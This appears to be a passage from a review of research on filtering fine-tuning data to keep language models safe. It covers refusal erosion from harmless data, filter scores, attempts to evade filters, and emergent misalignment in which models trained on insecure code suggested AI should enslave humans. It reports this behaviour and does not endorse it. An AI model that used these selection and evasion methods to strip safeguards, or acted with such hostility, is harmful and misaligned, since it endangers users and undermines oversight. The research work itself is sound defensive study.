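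Content screening would probably miss such a selection. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard on Alpaca's top 100 examples, and it flagged none. But fine-tuning newer models on this set did only modest damage. Average harmfulness on the same 520 requests, scored from 1 to 5, was 1.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for a smaller Llama model and 1.04 for Qwen3-4B. Llama 2 had scored 3.8 in the study by He and colleagues, though with a different judge. Openly harmful training data still pushed all three newer models above 4.5.

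Researchers published further methods for selecting damaging harmless data in 2025 and 2026, some of them as attacks and some as filters.

A provider could run the gradient score on every upload. If an attacker submitted only the 100 top-ranked examples, a fixed threshold might catch them, but a filter that removed a fixed 20% of each upload would leave most of them in. An adaptive attacker could also choose examples by some other measure of damage, and the provider's ranking would then help only to the extent that the two measures agreed.

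### Why the honest developer needs a better ranking

A malicious customer trains only on the top-ranked examples, so they need the ranking to be right only there. An honest developer trains on everything they keep, so the examples further down have to be safer than those at the top. The experiments with sets of 100 barely tested this.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They divided rankings of Alpaca and Dolly into five groups of 1,000 examples, from highest risk to lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. With a good ranking, harmful compliance should fall from each group to the next. They tried the gradient score of He and colleagues on three models and two datasets. Compliance fell at every step in only one of the six combinations, Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, where it went from 56.6% in the highest-risk group to 16.9%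 in the lowest.

For Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring of the five groups was the safest on both datasets, so a developer who dropped it would have removed the safest fifth of the data. On Dolly, its rate was 3.5%, compared with 38.7% for the middle group.

Wang and colleagues ran this test to promote their own new score, which ranked the groups correctly in 10 of 12 settings. That figure somewhat overstates how well the score works, because they sometimes computed it from a different version of the model when their first choice gave inconsistent rankings. They also acknowledge that malicious users could use the same scores to select the most damaging data.

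In another comparison, the older score worked on some models and failed on others, even for the examples it ranked highest. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-ranked Alpaca examples and tested them on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. For Llama 3, harmful compliance was 35.0%, compared with 15.0% after training on random examples. For Llama 3.1, it was 12.5%, lower than the 18.5% for random examples.

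They also removed the flagged examples and trained on the rest, as an honest developer would, using datasets of code, medical questions and maths. Compared with random removal, removing the examples flagged by the older score made the two Llama models safer in three of six cases and less safe in the other three. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 trained on medical questions, harmful compliance was 20.5%, compared with 11.0% after random removal.

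Results on a much larger dataset are no more encouraging. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples, and trained models on the rest. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests to which an attacker had added an optimised string of characters. Filtering with the score of He and colleagues changed the compliance rate from 47.7% to 46.3% for a small Qwen model, from 38.0% to 35.3% for a small Llama model, and from 48.3% to 49.0% for a small Olmo model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 11.7% to 9.3%, but removing 20% at random lowered it to 9.7%.

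The gradient score may therefore have been more useful as an attack on Llama 2 than it is as a filter for newer models. Ranking may still work, since all three newer papers report better results with their own scores. But a developer should test a ranking on the model they plan to train before using it to clean their data.

### Who can compute the score

Computing a model's gradients and reading its internal representations both require its weights. A developer training an open-weight model can do both, as can a provider, but a customer of a closed model cannot.

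An honest customer therefore cannot rank their data before uploading it, and must either rely on the provider to rank it or test the finished model. A malicious customer also cannot directly find the examples that would do the most damage.

Published findings about the data can partly make up for not having access to a model's weights. He and colleagues hoped their work would help users without that access find out which data had made a model less safe. For example, such a user can see that a dataset is full of numbered lists. But deleting every list would also remove a lot of useful data, and a malicious customer can read the same findings.

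### Ranking data with a stand-in model

A customer without the weights can also compute the score on an open-weight model that they hope will respond to the data similarly. To test this, He and colleagues fine-tuned three other models on the 100 Alpaca examples that ranked highest for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Model fine-tuned | Random examples | Top 100 by gradient | Top 100 by representation |
|---|---|---|---|
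| Llama-2-7B-Chat (used for ranking) | 13.0% | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 61.8% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 43.3% | 57.0% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The selected examples did more damage than random ones on every model, but the gap shrank as the models became less similar to the original. With examples selected by the gradient score, the gap was 53.5 percentage points on the original model, 33.0 on its larger version, 17.4 on the next generation of Llama and 14.6 on Google's Gemma. *Benign Samples Matter* also reports that examples selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat damaged other models, including a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

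These results are useful to an attacker, who needs a damaging set and can try several. They are much less useful to an honest customer, because He and colleagues transferred only the highest-ranked sets and did not check whether the examples that looked safest on Llama 2 were also safe for the other models. All the models in the table are also open-weight, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about closed models.

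Newer scores have done better in tests of the whole ranking. Wang and colleagues repeated their five-group test with their own score, using a stand-in model to rank the data in place of the one being trained. When Qwen3-8B ranked the data for Qwen3-32B, harmful compliance fell from 28.9% in the riskiest group to 2.0% in the safest. When it ranked the data for Llama-3.1-8B, the groups were again in the right order, but the rate fell only from 79.6% to 28.0%. In Llama's own rankings, the safest groups had rates between 0.4% and 13.8%. A stand-in from another model family may therefore get the order right but still leave a developer with data that isn't safe enough.

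Providers and open-weight developers may also want to score data with a small stand-in model, because it is cheaper to run. Reddy and colleagues scored all of Tulu 3 with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, which took about an hour on eight high-end processors. Removing the highest-scoring 20% of examples lowered the rate of successful attacks from 47.7% to 37.0% for a larger Qwen model, from 38.0% to 30.3% for the small Llama model, from 48.3% to 41.3% for Olmo, and from 11.7% to 7.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

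That is good evidence that an honest developer can use a stand-in for filtering, though the improvements were moderate and many attacks still succeeded. Removing 40% of the data instead of 20% raised the small Llama model's rate to 39.0%, slightly above its rate with no filtering.

The choice of stand-in can matter more on other tasks. Reddy and colleagues tried to trace a model's harmful answers on general topics back to insecure code in its training data, by checking whether insecure examples scored higher than secure ones. A Mistral model did this almost as well with a Qwen model's harmful answers as with its own. But when the Qwen model used the Mistral model's answers, it scored the insecure example higher in only 24.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who relied on that ranking would have removed mostly secure code.

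## DataShield and a developer cleaning its own data

DataShield, a filter published by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues in June 2026, looks for the harmless examples that most weaken a model's refusals. He and colleagues' gradient ranking has the same aim, but DataShield uses the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text. Because it needs the model's weights, it best suits an honest developer with an open-weight model.

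### Measuring a shift towards compliance

After harmless fine-tuning, a model might answer harmful requests because it no longer recognises them as harmful, or because it has become more willing to follow any instruction. Zhang and colleagues measured recognition and willingness separately in Llama 3 8B. For recognition, they compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, and for willingness, they compared activations during answers that comply and answers that refuse. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the model a long way towards compliance with harmful requests but barely changed the recognition measure, and the activations for harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters. The model could apparently still recognise a harmful request but had lost some of its tendency to refuse.

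DataShield therefore scores each training example by how far it pulls the model towards compliance. The developer starts with 100 harmful requests, each paired with one answer that complies and one that refuses. For each layer l, the method averages the activations over the complying answers and over the refusing ones, then subtracts:

v(l) = a_comply(l) − a_refuse(l)

The result is a direction in the space of activations that runs from refusing to complying. Some layers separate the two kinds of answer better than others. To choose one, the method measures how much the activations vary along v(l) between the two groups (B) and within each group (W), and picks the layer with the highest value of

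B / (B + W)

The ratio is close to 1 when the groups are far apart and each is tightly clustered. Selecting a layer by this ratio gave layer 14 for two of the three models tested and layer 19 for the third.

At that layer, let a(x, y) be the average activation over an answer y to the prompt x. Let y be the answer in the training data and y₀ the answer the original model would have given. The score is

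s(x, y) = ⟨a(x, y) − a(x, y₀), v̂⟩

where v̂ is the direction v rescaled to length 1. If the model's own answer sits at 0.3 along this direction and the training answer sits at 0.9, the example scores 0.6. The developer ranks all the examples and drops the highest scorers.

By this definition, an example scores zero if the model would have written the same answer anyway. Consistent with this, Fraser and colleagues found that training a Llama model on its own answers did little damage.

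Generating the model's own answer to every prompt takes too long, so DataShield uses the activation at the last token of the prompt instead. Zhang and colleagues defend this shortcut with a correlation above 0.9 between the average shift and GPT-4's rating of how compliant the answers were. But they compared averages over whole datasets, which included both complying and refusing answers. For Alpaca and Dolly, the answers were stock phrases such as "Sure! Allow me to". The filter has to rank thousands of examples that all comply, which is much harder than telling compliance from refusal.

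The high-scoring examples in Dolly tend to have long answers, and many are brainstorming tasks or open-ended questions. One is a rambling reflection on being a parent, and another explains how to fake a fever to get out of school, so the dataset is not entirely harmless. The low-scoring examples are mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. In the much larger Tulu 3 collection, Reddy and colleagues suspected other kinds of examples, including records of failed attempts to use software tools and answers that go straight to the point. A developer probably can't rely on a single list of risky formats for every dataset.

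### Removing the riskiest fifth

In the practical test, Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest scores and fine-tuned three open-weight models on the other 8,000 for three epochs. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard then judged their responses to harmful requests from DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI, a set that Qi and colleagues built in 2023.

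They also tested four rival rankings, removing the same share of the data each time:

- GradSafe pairs each prompt with the answer "Sure" and compares the resulting gradient with those of unsafe prompts.
- The gradient score is the ranking of He and colleagues.
- SEAL trains a separate ranker to favour examples that help with the task without weakening safety.
- LARF, which Li, Li and colleagues proposed in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, compares activations, as DataShield does, but chooses its layer by scaling each one up or down and watching how the model's refusals change.

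The table gives harmful compliance rates on DirectHarm4.

| | Llama 3.1, Alpaca | Llama 3.1, Dolly | Llama 3, Alpaca | Llama 3, Dolly | Qwen2.5, Alpaca | Qwen2.5, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.0% | 11.0% | 12.75% | 12.75% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| No filter | 61.75% | 80.5% | 23.75% | 79.0% | 61.75% | 78.5% |
| GradSafe | 58.25% | 78.75% | 17.75% | 74.25% | 59.75% | 74.25% |
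| Gradient score | 52.0% | 71.5% | 17.75% | 78.5% | 60.25% | 56.5% |
| SEAL | 42.5% | 53.75% | 16.25% | 66.75% | 43.75% | 55.25% |
| LARF | 39.5% | 50.25% | 15.0% | 62.5% | 34.75% | 52.25% |
| DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% | 14.25% | 60.0% | 26.75% | 51.25% |

DataShield did best in every column, but most of the filtered models were still far less safe than the originals. Llama 3.1 complied with 11% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 61.75% after training on unfiltered Alpaca, and 32.5% after training on the filtered version. For Llama 3 trained on Dolly, filtering reduced the rate from 79% to 60%. Averaged over the six columns, fine-tuning raised harmful compliance by 53 percentage points without a filter and by 28 with DataShield. A developer would have to set a very loose tolerance to accept a 28-point increase. Only Llama 3 trained on Alpaca returned close to its original compliance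 rate, and it had also lost the least safety without a filter.

The results look better on HEx-PHI, where all three models trained on filtered Alpaca ended within 2.5 points of their original rates. A developer who used only Alpaca and HEx-PHI would have concluded that the filter had more or less solved the problem.

The comparison does not include a run that removed a random 20% of the data, so part of the improvement could come from training on less data. That part is unlikely to be large, since GradSafe removed just as much and usually achieved little.

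Some of the figures for competing methods also look like copying errors. GradSafe has identical results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on Dolly, on all three sets of requests. The gradient score's results for Llama 3 on Dolly are identical to the unfiltered results for Qwen2.5. One of those two rows may be wrong, and if it is the unfiltered one, the baseline for Qwen2.5 is wrong.

LARF came closest, finishing 0.75 to 8 points behind. It ranked 10,000 Alpaca examples in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. DataShield took half an hour, the gradient score three and a half hours, and SEAL 40 hours on two processors. A small company could afford to try either of the two fastest methods.

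### Why the lowest-scoring examples look so safe

The paper's most impressive results come from a different experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on only the 1,000 examples with the lowest DataShield scores. On DirectHarm4, five of the six resulting models had harmful compliance rates between 0% and 3.25%, lower than before fine-tuning. The sixth, Qwen2.5 trained on Dolly, reached 10.2%. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples had rates between 45.5% and 91%. The score clearly separates the two ends of the ranking, but the experiment leaves out the large middle, which a developer who removes the top fifth would still train on.

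The amount of data matters as well as its quality. Training Llama 3 on 1,000 random Dolly examples gave a rate of 37%, and 10,000 random examples gave 79%. The 8,000 that remained after filtering gave 60%, so a large filtered dataset did more damage than a small unfiltered one.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance to the cumulative effect of all the training examples, which would explain why removing the riskiest ones helps only up to a point. Suppose each of the riskiest 2,000 examples pushes the model three units towards compliance, and each of the other 8,000 pushes it one unit. Removing the riskiest 2,000 reduces the total push from 14,000 units to 8,000, or 57% of the original. Real examples don't add up so neatly, but a filter can rank every example correctly and still leave most of the problem in place.

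A ranking can also succeed at the top and fail at the bottom, as the gradient score did on Dolly. Zhang and colleagues ranked examples by Llama Guard's estimate of how likely they were to be unsafe. For Llama 3 and Dolly, the 1,000 highest-ranked examples gave a rate of 82.5%, not far below DataShield's 91%. But the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples gave 66.75%, well above the 37% for random examples.

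Most developers could not train on only the safest 1,000 examples, because that would mean discarding about 98% of Alpaca or 93% of Dolly. The remaining examples would also be unsuitable for many products. A company building a general assistant, for example, needs the open-ended answers that DataShield ranks as most dangerous. The paper reports no measure of task performance, so it is unknown how much even the 20% cut reduces a model's usefulness.

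### Which threats the 2026 papers test

Zhang and colleagues introduce their filter by saying that fine-tuning services give attackers a new opportunity, and they cite experiments in which a few malicious examples removed a model's refusals. In their opening diagram, however, the attacker only sends a harmful request to a model that has already been fine-tuned on harmless data. Their experiments match the diagram, since they train only on Alpaca and Dolly and include no attempt to get harmful examples past the filter.

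The results are therefore evidence about accidental safety loss. They don't show how much harm an adaptive attacker could still do with examples rewritten to get low DataShield scores.

Hu and colleagues meant GradShield to cover both intentional and accidental harm. They tested it on data that mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 ordinary ones. When the harmful examples came from one openly harmful dataset, the filter reduced compliance with harmful requests from 98% to 1%.

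They also tried to evade the filter by starting every harmful answer with "I can help with this," because GradShield's safety score treats "I" as the start of a refusal. Harmful compliance was still only 7% after filtering, compared with 100% without a defence. This is a fair test of an obvious trick, but it doesn't show how the filter would perform against an adaptive attacker.

To represent users who don't know that their data is harmful, Hu and colleagues used 100 examples that train a model to take on a new, obedient identity. Qi and colleagues had designed that dataset as an attack. GradShield cut the resulting harmful compliance from 75% to 1%. This is a strong result, but an honest developer's data would rarely resemble these examples.

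Hu and colleagues also found that the filter stopped separating good examples from bad when they computed the scores with a model already trained on harmful data. An honest developer who downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned should therefore test whether it still refuses harmful requests before using it to clean data.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) presents TOSS, a method that drops individual tokens from training and keeps the rest of the example. TOSS scores each token using two reference models, one trained on harmful data and one on useful data. A token gets a high risk score if the model trained on harmful data predicts it much better than the other does, and training ignores the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. The paper sets out no formal threat model and does not test TOSS against an adaptive attacker.

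In the main experiment, about a fifth of the training data was openly harmful. GPT-4o compared each filtered model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data, so a score of 50% means no improvement. On HEx-PHI, Llama 3 with TOSS won 87.5% of the comparisons. When Li and colleagues used data without openly harmful content, it won only 55.8%, almost the same as SEAL. Most of the gain in the main experiment evidently came from removing openly harmful material. A win rate also doesn't show how many harmful requests the model would fulfil.

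Later in the year, the DataShield team returned to accidental harm in *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which defines the threat as honest users who unknowingly make a model harmful while training it for a narrow task. The paper includes no tests against an attacker. DataRx selects safety examples to add to the developer's data and removes nothing from it. It favours harmful requests that the model currently handles badly, on the theory that the model would learn little from refusals it already gives.

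Adding randomly chosen examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, equal to 1% of the training data raised Llama 3's average harmful compliance across seven tasks from 20.2% with no safety data to 59.2%. Some of the supposedly safe answers in BeaverTails aren't refusals. Asked about slipping an insect into someone's food, one gives advice on getting a friend to eat insects. Choosing the examples with DataRx lowered the rate to 13.7%. DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests, which explains part of its advantage over random selection, but two other methods that also selected refusals did less well, at 27.9% and 31.1%.

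The same experiments cast doubt on the finding by Eiras and colleagues that fine-tuning on narrow tasks causes no accidental loss of safety. Raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ substantially increased the loss of safety for all three models on most of the tasks. It also generally improved accuracy, so an honest developer who tunes the settings for performance alone may well choose the more dangerous ones.

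### What an honest developer can check

An honest developer knows where its data came from and what the model is for, which a provider would have to take on trust. If a filter ranks a group of customer-service replies as risky, the developer can read them, find out who wrote them and decide whether the product needs them. Some high-scoring examples will be easy to remove because no product needs them. One of DataShield's top-ranked Dolly examples, for instance, answers a question about losing money with a garbled passage about a government regulation. A developer who gathered the data from the internet or from contractors knows less about it and may need to worry about what other people have put in it.

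The developer can also measure the model's safety before and after training, but a single test is not very informative. Fraser and colleagues ran the same benchmark five times on the same models at a sampling temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. In one case, a fine-tuned Llama model answered a request for an insult aimed at Asian students with a reprimand, then produced an insult when given the same prompt again.

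*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt once gave the wrong classification for 7.6% of prompts, and it recommends collecting at least three answers per prompt. Setting the temperature to zero makes results steadier but can hide risks that users will meet at higher settings. Fraser and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Llama models' average harmful compliance was always higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. They advise testing every setting that users will be able to choose.

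Repeating the test does not remove the variation that comes from training. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, five runs that differed only in the random seed were up to nine points apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about four. With that much variation, a developer who trains one model with a filter and one without could easily see a gap of up to about 11 points by chance. With five runs of each, chance could still easily produce a difference of up to about five points between the averages.

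These figures are on the cautious side because they come from a small model and an unusually variable case. Still, DataShield's lead over LARF was never more than eight points on DirectHarm4, and the paper reports no repeated runs of that comparison. DataShield beat LARF in all six combinations of model and dataset, which would be surprising if the two were equally good, so it is probably better. But a developer shouldn't count on the difference in any one project. The reduction from 61.75% to 32.5% is much too large to dismiss as noise.

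Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the result can depend on the choice of test, so a developer should use more than one set of harmful requests, including some that resemble the product's likely misuse. The developer should also read some of the answers, because the refusal rate can improve even as some answers get worse. GPT-4o-mini refused more often after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, but one fine-tuned version wrote a death threat about voting, and the researchers saw nothing like that from the original.

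This testing costs money, and on a hosted model it can cause trouble with the provider. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues paid $37.95 per run to train GPT-4o-mini on Dolly, so five runs would have cost about $190. They repeated the training only on the cheaper Alpaca data. Partway through, OpenAI warned them that their account had been flagged for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten questions in the safety benchmark. They dropped those questions and continued. Someone who tests open-weight models on their own hardware avoids such warnings.

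Finally, the developer can check whether the filtered model still performs its task by setting aside some task examples before training and comparing the model with one trained on all the data. Safety scores alone are not enough because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect one. Hu and colleagues made this comparison for GradShield and found only small changes in accuracy, which fell from 97% to 94% on an easy set of science questions and from 81% to 79% on a harder one, and rose from 83% to 87% on school maths. Each test used only 100 questions, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

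Another useful comparison is a model trained with the same share of data removed at random. If that model is just as safe, the ranking made no difference and the developer can skip it. The original model's scores are also a useful baseline, because a filter that halves the damage may still leave a model too unsafe to release. In that case, the developer can lower the learning rate, add well-chosen refusals or start from a different model.

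### Why nobody can impose a filter on an open-weight model

All these checks depend on the developer wanting to know the answer. A person who wants a harmful open-weight model can skip the filter, and the model trains equally well without it. No provider sees the data or the finished model. The model's licence might require filtering, but the licensor could not tell whether anyone had complied.

The attack doesn't need much equipment either. Fraser and colleagues note that small open-weight models are fairly easy to fine-tune on consumer hardware. They also describe earlier work by Simon Lermen and Charlie Rogers-Smith, who cheaply trained Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters on harmful data. The original models refused every unsafe instruction in the test, and the trained ones refused about 1%.

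If a filter catches a share c of attacks when someone runs it, and attackers run it with probability p, it stops a share p × c of attacks. For a malicious user of an open-weight model, p is zero, so even a perfect filter would stop none of these attacks.

Any defense that can stop this user has to be built into the weights before release, for example by training the model to be harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes.

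## Insecure code as training data

The filters described so far mostly look for examples that make a model more willing to follow harmful requests. Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different kind of damage in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, the models gave hostile or harmful answers to questions that were unrelated to code and didn't ask for anything harmful.

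The dataset has 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for help with a Python task, and the response contains a security flaw that the user did not request and is not told about. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026, and Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the main figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice. The effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

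The 20% figure comes from eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Betley and colleagues chose these eight after the fact because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. That is still far too high for a product, but the 20% figure overstates how often an ordinary user would see the problem.

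### The same code with a stated purpose

The original study also had two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The first pairs the same requests with secure code. The second keeps the insecure responses but changes the requests so that the user explicitly asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security. Neither control caused broad misalignment in the original tests.

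The second result is surprising because the model learns to write exactly the same flawed code. Betley and colleagues suggested that a well-meaning assistant might write vulnerable code for a teacher, but that one that gives it to an unsuspecting user looks malicious, and that the model learns the malice along with the code.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared the gradients that the two datasets produce in the Qwen model before any fine-tuning on them. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions, even though the responses were identical. The opposition may partly be an artefact of subtracting an average gradient before the comparison. If that average covered both datasets, two equally large groups with different means would always land on opposite sides of it. But the groups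 did separate, so the stated purpose changes what the model would learn from the same code.

This is a problem for any filter that scores only the response, because it must treat the two datasets alike. It either blocks the security teacher's data or lets the harmful version through. A filter that also reads the prompt can separate them, but if mentioning a class is enough to get flawed code through, an attacker can add that to the prompts too.

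In the original tests, that trick would not have helped the attacker, because the stated purpose removed the broad effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that some of that effect can remain. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching version seven times, and it almost never gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%, so this weakness varies greatly between models.

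### One dataset, two threat models

A company might fine-tune a coding assistant on its own old software without noticing the software's many security flaws. An attacker might upload the same file because they have read about emergent misalignment. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) counts the insecure-code dataset as an attack and the teaching version as benign when testing automated auditors. Those labels are reasonable for an experiment, but they can't be used to infer a real customer's motives.

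If the two files are identical, no filter that reads only the file can tell the customers apart. At best, the data changes the odds:

P(attack | D) / P(honest | D) = [P(D | attack) / P(D | honest)] × [P(attack) / P(honest)]

Suppose one customer in 1,000 is malicious, and a malicious customer is ten times as likely as an honest one to upload a file like this. The odds that such a file comes from a malicious customer are then about 1 to 100, so if a provider banned everyone who uploaded one, about 99% of the people it banned would be honest.

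The provider can refuse the job without knowing the customer's motive, because the finished model would be equally harmful whether the flaws were accidental or deliberate. Motive matters more for later decisions, such as whether to tell the customer which examples are flawed.

The accident may also be rarer than the experiments suggest. Every response in the original dataset is flawed, which would be unusual even in a careless company's data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) notes that the datasets known to cause the effect are typically synthetic, which leaves the role of naturally occurring data unclear. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with their own insecure code. Data written by people had a weaker effect, causing broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned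 model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Most real code collections also contain plenty of good code. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect code and found almost no effect on its moral alignment, even when only 10% of the code was correct. The paper gives contradictory accounts of how much harm small amounts of bad data do, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

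Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result when they mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But the misalignment came back when a system prompt told the models to answer in the form of a Python string. The rates then rose to 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the mix.

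That should worry an honest developer, because a coding assistant regularly receives prompts that look like code, so the conditions that bring out the misalignment could be part of its normal use. Its users will seldom ask what it would wish for or what it thinks of humanity, though, and the experiment doesn't measure how it would behave on ordinary programming work.

### Results on larger models

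Most of the experiments on harmless data used small models, but emergent misalignment also affects some very large ones. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the test on four models, using the same eight questions and 30 answers to each. GPT-4o scored the alignment of each answer from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
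|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

All four models became much less aligned after training on insecure code. Training on secure code also lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, about a third of the drop from insecure code, so the security flaws did not cause all of the damage.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models and found a less consistent effect. They also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, and counted a model as affected if the version trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, were affected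 with both seeds. Three others were affected with one. Two models are too few to establish a size threshold, but a provider can't assume that a larger model is safer.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to training for too long. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early prevented it, and the model kept at least 90% of its progress on the task. Customers could not stop GPT-4o's training partway, but cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the model's misalignment.

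But the task here was writing insecure code, so a developer whose training code is flawed by accident would still get a model that writes vulnerable software, even if early stopping kept its other behavior good. When the training data was reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while preserving 90% of the task learning.

### Scoring data for changes in character

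A provider could use a code scanner to look for security flaws, but it would need other checks for medicine, law and every other subject its customers work on. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, proposes a more general method. The method scores each training example by how far it would push a model towards an unwanted trait, such as malice or sycophancy (flattering the user and agreeing too readily).

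The score has the same form as the one in DataShield, but it measures a shift towards the trait instead of a shift towards compliance. The method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language and collects the model's activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that do not. The persona vector v is the difference between the two averages. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score as

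s(x, y) = ⟨v, a(x, y) − a(x, y₀)⟩

Comparing the training response y with y₀, the response the original model would have given, could also help distinguish the teaching control from the insecure-code data. If a user asks for vulnerable code for a class, the original model may well write some, so y would differ little from y₀. If the user just wants a working program, the model would more often write secure code, so a flawed y would differ more.

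*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that this score flags examples that are likely to change a model's character but that filters based on language models miss. This is plausible because such filters normally assess the text by itself, while the score depends on how the text differs from what a particular model would write.

Even very capable AI judges struggle to predict such changes. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether frontier models could tell from samples of training data whether fine-tuning on the data would cause failures such as deception or sycophancy. Guessing would score 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 51.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8%. Many of the datasets contained bad examples that the researchers had selected because a safety monitor missed them. This made the test hard, but an attacker would select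 examples in the same way.

Kowal and colleagues tested the persona score as a filter on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four datasets that were each half good and half bad examples. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally made the fine-tuned models less "evil", as rated by an AI judge. But the score became less reliable when the training subject was far from the trait, as with incorrect maths solutions. The insecure code dataset left little damage to prevent, because training the Qwen model on the whole mixture gave an evil score of only about 1 out of 100.

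The persona score took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions, which are based on gradients, took over 19 minutes. Both methods need the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't run either. Like the gradient ranking, the persona score can be used for an attack. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of a mixed dataset could produce a much more "evil" model than training on all of it.

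A customer without the weights could use something closer to the forecasting system that Chen and colleagues built. An AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already picks bad answers in a multiple-choice test. The system was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. Chen and colleagues also used its ratings to remove examples from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations. The resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but in open-ended conversations they did little better than models trained on all the data.

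For some data, a simpler tool may be enough. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) found that WildGuard, an ordinary harmfulness classifier, distinguished bad advice from good almost perfectly in an even mixture of the two. But as with openly harmful data, a filter may have to catch nearly all of the bad advice, because training on a random 5% of a bad-advice dataset, about 300 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than training on the whole dataset. The most damaging examples also differed between models and, as with harmless data, a ranking made with one model worked less well on another.

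### What an honest developer can do about flawed code

The most direct remedy is to repair or delete the insecure code, which a developer can find by running a security scanner over the training responses and asking a programmer to read a sample. The secure-code control supports this, since GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned when trained on the same requests with secure responses. A developer who needs vulnerable examples, perhaps to train a model that finds security flaws, should state that purpose in the prompts.

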